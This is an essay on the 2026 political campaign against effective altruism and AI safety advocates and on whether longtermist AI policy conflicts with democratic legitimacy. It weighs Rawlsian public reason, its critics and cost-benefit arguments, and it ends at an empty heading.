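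In February 2026 the administration blamed effective altruism for a dispute with Anthropic that was not about human extinction. Anthropic wanted to exclude two military uses of its Claude models. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) identifies them as mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth, the defence secretary, replied on 27 February in a post reproduced in Peacock's *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026). He accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism while trying to strong-arm the military. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government more often gives to firms it suspects of ties to hostile states.

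Hegseth applied the name "effective altruism" to a position that doesn't depend on the movement. A civil libertarian who has never heard of it could object to mass surveillance, and a retired general could want a human being to decide when a weapon fires.

### The campaign of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the leading companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave a fairly mild answer at a defence conference. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports him saying that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop", but that the free market, cooperation across the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms. He addressed the warning on its merits, and an admirer of effective altruism could have given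 the same answer.

The following week, officials criticised the movement itself. Scribner (2026) collected their remarks in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI czar who still advised him, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to effective altruism, whose proposed rules could handicap the United States against its competitors. Trump phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a live interview and told him that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

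A memo then began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in the Axios article *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that a Trump political adviser from outside the White House had written it. The adviser named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the people who built the effective altruist network, and accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living. The adviser also raised abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", but did not directly tie any of them to Amodei.

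These accusations don't fit together well, because people behind a hoax know that what they are saying is false, while followers of an ideology believe it, perhaps too firmly. Andreessen's distinction between Baptists and Bootleggers allows for both, but he would still have had to show who belonged in which group. Trump's remark is also a forecast about machines, and describing effective altruists' views on other subjects can't show that it is correct.

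### Sankar's vanguard

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, made a better argument than any of these in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, an essay for The Free Press. Sankar (2026) calls effective altruism the unseen force behind talk of AI safety. He objects first to its impartiality. If a common calculus ranks everyone's needs, he asks, why should one country or one species come first, and why should parents value their own children above countless future generations?

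Sankar's main objection is political. Lenin held that workers left to themselves would fight for better wages but not for revolution, so a disciplined party of people who understood history had to lead them. Sankar describes this party, known as the vanguard, as a small group that claims "privileged insight into humanity's future" and a right to force others to comply. He thinks the people who warn of doom are its modern equivalent, because they expect to chart the future of AI and have everyone else obey.

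Sankar can make his argument without settling whether the forecasts are right or any other technical question, because being right about superintelligence would not entitle a few hundred researchers to govern everyone else. Rawls's objection to enforcing Boniface VIII's teaching likewise didn't require the teaching to be false. Trump, however, would have to show that the forecasts are wrong to justify the word "hoax".

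However, he has to show that the advocates claim a right to compel people, and most of them claim only a right to persuade. Coxon resigned, posted a warning and gave interviews. Others ask Congress to pass laws, which it can reject or later repeal. By contrast, when Lenin's party lost the 1917 election to Russia's Constituent Assembly, it shut the assembly down after a single sitting. Vanguards claim to know something that most people do not, but so do epidemiologists and flood engineers, and democracies depend on them.

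The comparison fits AI companies better than people who lobby for laws. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos models only to organisations it had vetted, and voters had no say in which ones. Any company that decides alone how dangerous a system it will build is shaping other people's future, whether it is cautious or reckless. But the usual remedy for unaccountable private power is legislation, which is what Sankar's opponents are asking for. He could reply that a new agency might be staffed by the same few people. That would be a good reason to limit the agency's powers and let elected politicians overrule it, but not to reject legislation altogether.

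### The same complaint from left and right

Sankar's complaint has a left-wing precedent. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) described effective altruism as a conservative project that concentrated decisions in "a small set of technocrats". In September, while the administration was mocking the movement, Torres (2026) called it a dangerous cult in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. Futrelle's *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (2026), in the left-wing magazine The Nation, argued that the movement's excesses were far worse than the doom-mongering Trump complained about. Both sides object to a rich, unelected group with unusual beliefs, and both often cite Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist and cryptocurrency founder who went to prison for fraud.

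Sacks wants to remove regulatory barriers, whereas Torres wants incoming Democrats to deal urgently with an "out-of-control AI race". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that arguments about apocalypse draw attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Lennard and Sankar can agree that such arguments are harmful but disagree about military AI, which is part of the business of Sankar's company, Palantir.

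Some other critics of the movement want rules for AI. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines drone safety being left to bloggers worried about superintelligent dogs with thumbs. In reality, experienced aviation engineers spent years studying how drones might hit passenger jets or fall on people, and Greenwood presents the slow, boring regulation that followed as the right model. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and wants humanists to lead instead.

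Critics on the left and right also disagree about who belongs to the group. Gebru and Torres include Andreessen and other accelerationists, some of whom now advise the president, while Sankar's vanguard consists of the people who want to slow AI down. Even if everything both sides say about effective altruism were true, it would not settle whether to restrict AI.

### What the campaign leaves unanswered

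The attack on Amodei depends partly on calling him an effective altruist. He has said in interviews that he is not one. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." These denials deserve only moderate weight. Scribner cites Time magazine's finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement, and Torres counts Amodei among the first effective altruists. People can also drop a name and keep the ideas, as Compact, a magazine critical of the movement, says many did after Bankman-Fried's disgrace. But even proof that Amodei belonged to the movement would not show that the case for his warnings depends on its doctrine.

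Compact complains that effective altruists treat a father's preference for his daughter's smile over a stranger's as a defect of evolution. Many reasonable people would reject such a morality. But a father who cares only about his daughter still has an excellent reason to want her not to die.

Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that hostility to AI appeared to grow during the campaign. Coxon's warning and several other resignations came in the same weeks and may have contributed, so this doesn't establish that the campaign backfired. Still, officials cannot easily dismiss a worry as belonging to a fringe sect while it is spreading among people with no ties to that sect.

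Calling a view un-American doesn't rebut the evidence for it, and neither does tracing its history to eugenics. Some conservatives also dislike the method. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, written for the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) criticised officials for making flimsy allegations of security threats and berating businesses on social media.

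Each camp also accuses the other of running a coordinated campaign, and both accusations may be true. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges that a network of effective altruists planned and carried out an effort to win public support for a slowdown. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts attacking safety advocates and found that accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups had written or amplified many of them. Johnston found the posts through keyword searches, so the collection can't be used to estimate what share of all criticism came from such accounts, and some of the most frequent posters had no known industry ties.

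### The parity objection

Accelerationism also rests on contested values. Accepting Andreessen's charge of murder, for example, means counting deaths that an uninvented technology might have prevented as killings by whoever delayed it, which is not how most people, or any criminal court, understand murder. His vision of the future is just as disputable. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* (2023) highlights his vision of 50 billion people settling other planets. The memo's author mocks effective altruists for caring about hypothetical future people, but Andreessen's plans also include many such people.

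The administration adds a contested view of national power. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, traces its policy to Sacks's premise that China, rather than catastrophic risk, is the overriding threat. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) explains that once officials treat American technological primacy as a matter of national security, they can oppose any slowdown as dangerous. Reasonable citizens disagree about how much primacy is worth and how much risk of disaster they would accept to keep it. Soon after the manifesto appeared, Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* similarly compared effective altruism with the online movement for "effective accelerationism", arguing that adherents of either could use it to justify nearly anything they wanted to do.

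The parity objection is that a test of legitimacy must apply to both sides. A strict test excludes any policy that depends on a belief reasonable people reject. It may rule out a ban on advanced AI because of its premises about the far future, and a subsidy for an AI race because of its premises about national greatness. Rawls's proviso lets both sides argue from their worldviews if they also offer sufficient public reasons. The administration can appeal to common defence and medical cures, and safety advocates can appeal to the prevention of mass death. No consistent test rules out the advocates just for having a worldview. But the objection doesn't show that any safety policy passes, since both sides might fail.

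### The presumption of liberty

Accelerationists have a good counter-reply. They want the state to leave people alone, while the other side wants it to stop people from building something. On this view, an official who wants to stop someone from writing software has to justify doing so, but the person writing it owes nobody a justification. If neither worldview can justify a law, there should be no law, and the accelerationists get what they want by default.

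Versions of this presumption appear in the theory behind the charge. Gaus held that the state should leave people free where it cannot justify a restriction to all reasonable citizens. Rawls accepted a weaker version, which requires the state to have sufficient reason to restrict conduct but gives no particular liberty special priority. He did not count running a business as a basic liberty, so on his view a law limiting what an AI company may build would need a reason, but not as extraordinary a reason as a law limiting worship.

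The presumption is weaker still where one person's freedom puts others in danger. Someone who builds a dam above a village exposes the villagers to a risk of drowning that they never agreed to, and they don't need a theory of the far future to demand an inspection. If advanced AI is like the dam, leaving developers alone lets them impose a risk on everyone else, which also needs justifying. If it is like ordinary software, the presumption holds. Like the villagers, advocates don't have to prove that a disaster will happen, but they do have to produce evidence of danger, since otherwise anyone could have any activity banned by imagining a disaster.

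The administration can't rely on the presumption for much of what it has done, because it has not left people alone. In June it imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, and the company shut off access to them. Masnick observed that investors who had accused the Biden administration of wanting to shut down powerful models were now cheering. The February order against Anthropic had barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. Gellis and Masnick report that in August a federal judge in California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation that violated the First Amendment. Anthropic was also suing in Washington, and *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reported on 25 September that the company had lost.

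These acts were coercive, whatever the courts finally decide about their legality, and officials owed the same kind of justification for them that they demand from safety advocates. The presumption of liberty protects developers from government interference, so officials cannot use it to justify punishing one developer for attaching conditions to its product.

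## The argument that longtermist policy conflicts with democratic self-government

Some scholars who accept that existential risk is real and that governments should act on it make a more careful version of Sankar's complaint about a vanguard. They object to a small group deciding, by its own values, which risks humanity should run and what people should give up to avoid the others. Their objection, like Sankar's, would hold even if the group turned out to be right.

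### The techno-utopian approach

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the study of existential risk, the field they worked in. Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" had shaped the field from the start. This approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (which counts creating more happy people as a gain) and strong longtermism (which holds that effects on the far future can matter more than saving millions of people today). They offered this as a simplified model and accepted that not every writer in the field held every part of it.

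Like Torres, Cremer and Kemp object to how Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe. His 2013 definition includes any failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature, even if people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years. The philosopher Toby Ord avoids this in *The Precipice* by referring only to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and leaving people to discuss what that potential is once they are safe. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can list the threats to something without first saying what it is. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe, but someone who values equality more than technology might disagree.

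Cremer and Kemp also think few people share these values. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of respondents were men. Neither survey covered the general public, so this is thin evidence about its views, and Cremer and Kemp concede that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked. A view's unpopularity has no bearing on its truth, as they add, but it matters to who should have a say, since everyone would have to live with the results.

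Cremer and Kemp make an exception for extinction, because people with very different values have good reason to want to prevent it. Some philosophers think extinction would be bad because of the suffering involved, not because billions of people would never be born. Cremer and Kemp therefore propose studying what could kill everyone, and how likely it is, separately from which future would be best. A legislature could then receive a forecast of deaths without also receiving a theory of humanity's potential.

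In their democratic critique of longtermism, Cremer and Kemp ask for stricter policy on AI development than the worldview they are criticising. Ord ranked AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet *The Precipice* recommended research into safe AGI instead of delaying AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. Cremer and Kemp suspect that this is because the techno-utopian future needs AGI. They would have considered moratoria, transparency measures and surveys of citizens.

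### Emergency powers and citizens' assemblies

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in the book version of *Democratising Risk*, worry most about what governments might do in the name of survival. They call the way governments use emergency powers to reassert their authority in a crisis the "Stomp Reflex". Their closest precedent for an existential threat is nuclear war. The United States responded to it by giving the president sole power to launch a nuclear attack and by building a vast system of military secrecy. They judge that this made the country less democratic and not necessarily safer.

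Cremer and Kemp fear that the techno-utopian approach could justify almost any sacrifice, because it would look small beside trillions of future lives. In a 2019 article, Bostrom considered technologies that might let small groups devastate civilisation. He described a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officials monitor the recordings and can send in the police. Some readers take this as a thought experiment, but Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom published it in a policy journal and included a box of policy implications.

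The nuclear example is awkward for the argument, though, because the officials who created those powers feared a war in their own lifetimes and needed no theory about the far future. Fear of mass death can erode democracy without longtermism, so a government that avoided longtermist arguments would still need limits on its emergency powers.

As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp want deliberative assemblies to consider policies for reducing existential risk, and a wider group of ordinary citizens to approve them. They argue that humanity's survival concerns everyone, that large, diverse groups can make better decisions than small groups of experts, and that voters are unlikely to accept a plan that sacrifices many of them for a distant utopia. They cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and fight fewer wars, and that citizens who deliberate about climate change often end up wanting more action.

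This is much more than democracies usually require. A parliament that debates and passes an AI law has authorised it whether or not an assembly met. Cremer and Kemp can reply that parliaments hear disproportionately from well-funded think tanks, and they mention one that carried existential risk scholars' recommendations into the British government. That is a reason to widen the advice legislators get, but it does not make the laws they pass illegitimate.

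### The Substitution Test

Gregory and Maheshwari, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, make the stronger claim that no democracy can redesign itself around the far future and remain a democracy. They criticize institutional longtermism, which Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, define as the view that, in judging institutions, we should often give significant weight to their expected long-term effects. Gregory and Maheshwari do not object to environmental rules, infrastructure planning or research funding, which democracies already manage.

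Gregory and Maheshwari start from the fact that people alive now pay for long-term programmes while most of the benefits go to people who cannot yet vote. Voters will therefore be tempted to cut such programmes, especially in a recession. To prevent these cuts, Gregory and Maheshwari argue, longtermists need permanent institutions, irreversible decisions, experts in charge, protection from public pressure, and priority for future people whenever their interests conflict with those of the living.

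The Substitution Test takes four features of democracy and replaces them one at a time:

1. Officials normally have to seek a new mandate every few years. Give that power instead to a Future Generations Council whose members serve for life, and voters can no longer dismiss people whose judgement they reject.
2. A later majority can normally repeal what an earlier one passed. Require a 90 per cent vote to change AI safety rules, and citizens in 2075 must live under the rules of 2025 even if most of them think the rules are wrong.
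3. Officials normally answer to the people who live under their decisions. Let a board acting for future people overrule the present majority, with a budget that legislators can't touch, and its members answer only to their own idea of what posterity wants.
4. Citizens can normally keep arguing about what kind of future they want. Give a panel of AI safety experts binding authority over technology policy, or fix the goals of a powerful AI system permanently, and the argument is over.

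Gregory and Maheshwari compare this to replacing the parts of a car. A car with new wheels is still a car, but someone who also replaces the engine, transmission, steering and frame is building something else. The country could still hold elections after all four changes, but those elections would decide very little. They accept that such a system might govern well and might even be worth having, and deny only that it would be democratic.

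Democracies already shield some officials and rules from majorities. American Supreme Court justices serve for life, and Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that abolishes democracy or the protection of human dignity. Gregory and Maheshwari mention the Supreme Court and the Federal Reserve, but argue that the problem is multiplying such bodies. The German example suggests that what a constitution entrenches also matters. A ban on abolishing elections protects the power of later majorities to govern, which a ban on changing a safety standard would limit.

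The argument's weakest step is its assumption, made before the test begins, that longtermism needs the five requirements. A reader who commented on the essay objected that a single-minded longtermist might like them but that longtermism can do without them. A pandemic programme that a simple majority can cancel is still worth having, and a government could spend a tenth of its budget on the distant future and decide how to spend the rest in the usual way. Longtermists may also want later generations to keep the power to decide, because those generations will know more.

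Gregory and Maheshwari argue that even moderate longtermism leads to all five requirements, because quadrillions of future people outweigh the living. But that follows only if one adds up everyone's well-being and chooses the larger total. One can give the future significant weight and still often decide against it. The test therefore counts against a government that maximises expected value across millions of years, but not against one that merely thinks beyond the next election.

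Among the policies that AI safety advocates might favour, a licensing law that the next parliament can repeal leaves all four features in place, but a permanent expert veto does not. The same features also give democrats a reason to fear losing control of AI, because no later majority could change course if people could no longer correct or switch off the systems that governed their lives.

### Would Rawls's own parties give up the equal vote?

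The critics' worry is reasonable even if nobody holds the exact position they attack. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons start from Rawls's premises and come close to that position.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". These parties to the contract know general facts about the world but not their own class, talents, religion or generation. Rawls argued that they would insist on a set of equal basic liberties, including equal political liberty, which gives each citizen one vote and the same right to stand for office. Porter and Gibbons argue as follows:

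1. The parties don't know which generation they belong to, so they must choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.
2. An existential catastrophe would kill people or permanently prevent them from exercising a sense of justice and pursuing their own idea of a good life. These are the interests the parties most want to protect, so they would care greatly about reducing the risk.
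3. Democracies are poor at dealing with distant, unlikely or complicated dangers. A single vote rarely changes anything, so voters have little reason to inform themselves or correct their biases, and politicians concentrate on the next election.
4. Some system that kept the other liberties but not the equal vote might do better, and the only way to find out is to try.

Porter and Gibbons conclude that the parties have reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice, and could instead allow "political experimentalism", under which a society might, for example, give better-informed citizens more influence. They don't claim to know that democracy handles existential risk worse than the alternatives. They also say that the parties' reason may not be decisive, since they set aside Rawls's main argument for equal political liberty, that citizens need it for their self-respect.

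The first two premises are persuasive and do not depend on longtermism. Porter and Gibbons never say that creating more happy people would be good. They add that a single generation facing anything like Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in a century would want protection for its own members.

Porter and Gibbons illustrate the rest of the argument with a man who has to bet quickly on several horse races. He sees a colt hobble past with three legs in casts. The other horses may be in worse condition, but he has reason to doubt that the colt will win every race. A bettor who knew that the colt had beaten nearly every horse it had met would reconsider, and Porter and Gibbons accept that today's democracies outperform today's dictatorships. They reply that liberal institutions such as secure rights, rather than voting, may explain this, and that nobody has yet tested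 democracy against a liberal system without equal votes.

However, the fourth premise is so weak that it would count against almost any right. Censoring biology journals might also reduce some existential risk, and nobody can be sure that a free press always minimises it. If that kind of doubt gives the parties a reason to drop one guarantee, it gives them a reason to drop nearly all of them. Porter and Gibbons acknowledge that similar arguments might lead to further revisions of Rawls's principles. To weigh such a reason, the parties would need to know roughly how much safer the alternative would be, and Porter and Gibbons offer no estimate.

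The parties would also have to consider that an experiment that reduces some people's voting power may not end when the results come in, because those who gained power would have to agree to give it back. Citizens use their votes to defend their other liberties, so a lasting loss of voting power could lead to permanent oppression, which Porter and Gibbons define as an existential catastrophe. They rule out autocracy and require any political inequality to benefit everyone, but citizens with less political power would be less able to enforce that requirement. Porter and Gibbons leave the length of the experiments and the test for success to other work.

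Even if the argument succeeded, it would not yet justify leaving AI policy to experts. The parties may rely only on well-established facts, and Porter and Gibbons class misaligned AI among the risks whose status people still dispute. They base their case instead on asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

### Legitimacy when the stakes are high

Longtermists have a general argument for setting democratic objections aside. Barrett and Schmidt (2022) present it as the Stakes-Sensitivity Argument in *Longtermist political philosophy*, an earlier version of the same chapter. The argument is that when the stakes are high enough, good consequences outweigh considerations such as justice and legitimacy, as people often accept in wars and natural disasters. Decisions about institutions that affect the far future have very high stakes, so consequences should largely settle them.

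Barrett and Schmidt note that many people will reject the claim about stakes. On a person-affecting view, failing to create trillions of people is not a loss to weigh against present claims. They also find that longtermism conflicts with the main values of political philosophy, most sharply with legitimacy. On the usual theories, a legitimate government needs the consent of the governed, a fair democratic procedure, or a justification that all reasonable citizens can accept. Many longtermist policies might fail all three tests. Longtermists also cannot treat legitimacy as one more good to maximise, because it limits what a government may do, even for good ends.

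Their simplest and best reply is that efforts to prevent extinction may pass the test of public justification because extinction threatens people who are alive now. In the published chapter, Schmidt and Barrett call this speculative and put more weight on a survey in which most lawyers and laypeople said the law should protect future people much more than it does. The survey suggests that protecting future people is less eccentric than Cremer and Kemp imply, but wanting more protection for future people is very different from letting their interests override everyone else's.

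Another reply is that high enough stakes can themselves make a policy legitimate. The political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that an emergency can legitimize powers that would normally be illegitimate, and that climate change may be such an emergency. Longtermists could say the same of threats to the far future. Schmidt and Barrett are doubtful. They note that few theorists think a state can gain legitimacy by doing enough good, although most agree that it can lose legitimacy by behaving terribly. They add that a government in permanent emergency should alarm longtermists in particular, since it might make its own rule permanent.

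They also consider whether a state has to justify itself to future people. The philosopher Tyler John argues that it does, because today's governments coerce or dominate later generations much as they do the living. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman disagrees, because later generations can repeal today's laws. Beckman's answer depends on later generations keeping that power. If longtermists entrenched their policies as Gregory and Maheshwari fear, they would rule over the future people they meant to protect, and would owe them a justification too.

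Schmidt and Barrett conclude that longtermism is more likely to strengthen the practical case for democracy than to weaken it. Democracies seem to go to war less often, at least with one another, and have better human rights records. Schmidt and Barrett know of only one systematic comparison, which found that democracies also do more for future generations. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, similarly defend democratically governed market economies as the best way to navigate the far future. They think longtermists underestimate how well liberal institutions have held up despite earlier predictions of crisis.

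A democrat may find this support too conditional. Someone who backs democracy only because it gives the best long-run results would have to abandon it if rule by experts did better. Rawls had the same doubt about utilitarians' support for the basic liberties. Whether longtermists belong to an overlapping consensus on democracy depends on what they would do if they could overrule voters and had good evidence that it would save lives. Some would refuse because they value political equality in itself, which Schmidt and Barrett's definition allows a longtermist to do.

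### The case against public reason

The argument so far has assumed the charge's third premise, that a policy is illegitimate if it rests on a doctrine that reasonable people dispute. Many philosophers reject this premise.

In his 1990 article *Facing Diversity*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz criticized Rawls for recommending his principles of justice as a basis for agreement while declining to say that they were true. Raz argued that to recommend a theory of justice is to recommend it as sound. If Rawls's reason is that agreement keeps a society stable and united, he must think it true that stability and unity are worth having. A critic who tells longtermists not to impose their values faces the same problem, because that instruction also rests on a moral view.

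In *Against Public Reason* (2015), David Enoch argues that public reason doesn't answer the complaint that motivates it. That complaint comes from an actual person, who asks, "Why should your beliefs govern me?" Because actual people reject all sorts of things, defenders of public reason ask what reasonable people could accept. But if a developer objects to an AI law and is told that a more reasonable version of him or her would accept it, the developer is still under a law he or she rejects. Enoch also points out that some reasonable people reject the principle of public reason, so it seems to fail its own test.

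His most interesting objection is about what it means to act on a belief. Suppose a legislator votes to restrict an AI system because she thinks it could kill people. Her reason is the danger, not the fact that she believes in it, so she is not privileging her own opinions over other people's. Widespread disagreement should make her check her evidence and perhaps lower her confidence, but it does not give those who disagree a veto.

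The best Rawlsian answer to Raz concedes that Rawls's view has to assert at least one moral truth. Charles Larmore and David Estlund, who both defend versions of that view, accept this. For Larmore, this truth is that we have a duty to respect persons, which rules out forcing people to live by principles they could not reasonably accept. A view can assert such a truth and still leave aside whether longtermism is true. Rawls compared leaving aside such questions with a criminal trial, where a court excludes some evidence, even if it would reveal the truth, because the accused has a right to a fair hearing.

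The same answer deals with the charge of self-defeat. If "reasonable" people are those who already accept the duty to justify their use of power to one another, we should expect them to agree on public reason. The theory then sets out how people who share that commitment should live together. But it gives little reason to accept public reason to Raz or Enoch, who do not accept that the commitment takes this form.

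As for the legislator, Rawlsians can reply that Calvin might have said the same about Servetus. His reason for wanting the heretic dead was that heresy destroys souls, not that he believed it did. They can add that people who share power need a rule they can follow without first agreeing on who is right. This reply is strong where the state would be enforcing a religion or an ideal of life. Enoch can still answer that Calvin's mistake was to be wrong about heresy and about killing for it, and that no political principle can save people from bad judgement. The dispute is unresolved, so a critic who relies on the third premise has to defend it and can't simply cite Rawls.

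### Consent and accountability without public reason

Someone persuaded by Raz and Enoch can still object to much of what the democratic critics fear, because the objection doesn't depend on a theory of comprehensive doctrines. Hardly anyone personally consents to each law, but in a democracy people can vote out those who made it. A council with lifetime members and a guaranteed budget takes away that power, whatever the reasons for creating it, and so does an emergency decree with no end date.

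Accountability also requires officials and their advisers to disclose the values behind their advice. If an adviser tells a minister that an AI system carries an unacceptable risk, it matters whether the adviser is counting the deaths of people alive today or the loss of a future in which humanity settles space. Cremer and Kemp ask researchers to state such assumptions openly, and Enoch's legislator would want to know them too, because she has to judge whether the advice is sound.

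But this person can no longer say that a law is illegitimate because its sponsor is a longtermist, or even because longtermism was the main argument for it. If a legislature debated the law openly and the next one can repeal it, citizens who reject its reasoning can seek its repeal, just as they could with a tax they dislike.

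## Whether the case for AI safety needs longtermism

The first premise of the charge is that concern about existential risk from AI depends on a wider bundle of beliefs, of which critics most often have longtermism in mind. Defenders reply that extinction would kill everyone now alive, and that nobody needs a theory about the far future to object to that.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger sympathetic to effective altruism, argued in a 2022 post that longtermism and thoughtful concern for the next hundred years rarely lead people to do different things. People who expect dangerous AI within decades expect it to kill them and everyone they know, so he considers it unnecessary to start arguing for AI safety from the moral worth of people living thousands of years from now.

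Alexander constructed a case where the two outlooks diverge, though it took some effort. Suppose a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or buy a 1 per cent chance of preventing a war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options do the same expected good for people alive today, and only concern for future generations favours trying to prevent the war. Alexander doubts that anyone will face such a choice. He is probably right about donors, but a government deciding whether to delay a technology faces a different kind of trade-off.

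Toby Ord is a longtermist, yet in *The Precipice* he treats the far future as only one of several reasons to care about extinction. He starts with the harm to people alive at the time, then adds the loss of everything later generations might have been and done. He also thinks we owe something to the past, because earlier generations handed down projects that would end with us. He argues that humanity, like a person, can have a reckless character, and that it shows one when it gambles with its own survival. Finally, humans may be the only beings in the universe who can act for moral reasons.

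A traditionalist who dislikes utilitarianism might find the debt to ancestors the most compelling of these reasons. But some of them are less useful in a legislature, because reasonable citizens can deny that they owe the dead anything or that the universe would be worse without us. The interest in not being killed is the reason that most clearly needs no wider doctrine. Legislators can also appeal to Rawls's idea that citizens share an interest in their society continuing from one generation to the next, which doesn't involve adding up future lives.

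### The cost-benefit case

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, uses standard cost-benefit analysis to work out how much a government should spend on protecting the living, since concern for them does not determine the amount. US agencies already use this method for road safety and pollution rules. Neither Shulman nor Thornley is hostile to longtermism. Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes, and Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

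Agencies using this method look at how much people pay to reduce a small risk of death, or how much extra pay they want for accepting one. Suppose workers want an extra $1,180 a year to do a job with an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Ten thousand of them would together receive $11.8 million for one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

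Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They calculate its benefit to Americans as follows:

1. A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 5 billion people. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American's chance of dying in one is at least five in nine.
2. Cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point over the decade therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives on average, in a population of 330 million.
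3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays all the costs at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later, discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces this to $646 billion.

The programme easily passes a cost-benefit test, and about 80 per cent of the life-years it saves would go to Americans already alive. That share is worth $517 billion, so the programme would pay for itself even if later generations were given no weight. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures throughout. If the programme reduces risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they think more likely, and a life is valued at $11.8 million with a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

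The weakest figure is the 0.1 percentage point by which the programme is supposed to reduce the risk of catastrophe over the decade. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85 per cent, based on Ord's estimates, so the programme would have to remove roughly a twentieth of it. That seems modest, but they don't show that the programme would achieve it.

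COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, so their pandemic measures would be worth paying for even if nothing worse ever happened. They have no comparable record for AI, and they call their AI estimates the most speculative.

AI also accounts for little of the cost, with at most $10 billion going to research on safety and governance. On the same cautious assumptions, that spending would break even if it cut the decade's risk of global catastrophe by about one chance in 65,000. A sceptic might accept that such a small reduction in risk justifies research grants and still want much better evidence before supporting a law that stops companies from building something.

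### What 0.1 percentage point is worth

A simpler example counts only the lives of Americans alive today, leaving out foreigners and future generations. Suppose a policy reduces the chance that AI kills all 340 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points. On average, it saves 340,000 lives. At $13 million each, a round figure somewhat above the one for 2021, those lives are worth about $4.4 trillion.

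The result depends above all on how probable the disaster is and how much the policy changes that probability. A policy can't cut the risk by 0.1 percentage point unless the risk is at least that large. If the true effect is a hundred times smaller, the benefit falls to $44 billion. The policy might also raise the risk, for example by moving the work to less careful developers. If it has a 60 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage point and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, the average gain is only 68,000 lives.

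The total also depends on the value assigned to a statistical life, which economists usually measure from risks of around 1 in 10,000. This example applies it to a risk ten times larger, which implies that every American, children included, would pay $13,000 for the extra safety. Many families could not afford that. Discounting at 7 per cent over ten years would halve the total again. Even after all these corrections, a policy could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, provided that it does reduce the risk. People who dispute that it would are arguing about AI and policy rather than about the moral status of people not yet born.

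### Keeping longtermism out of the budget

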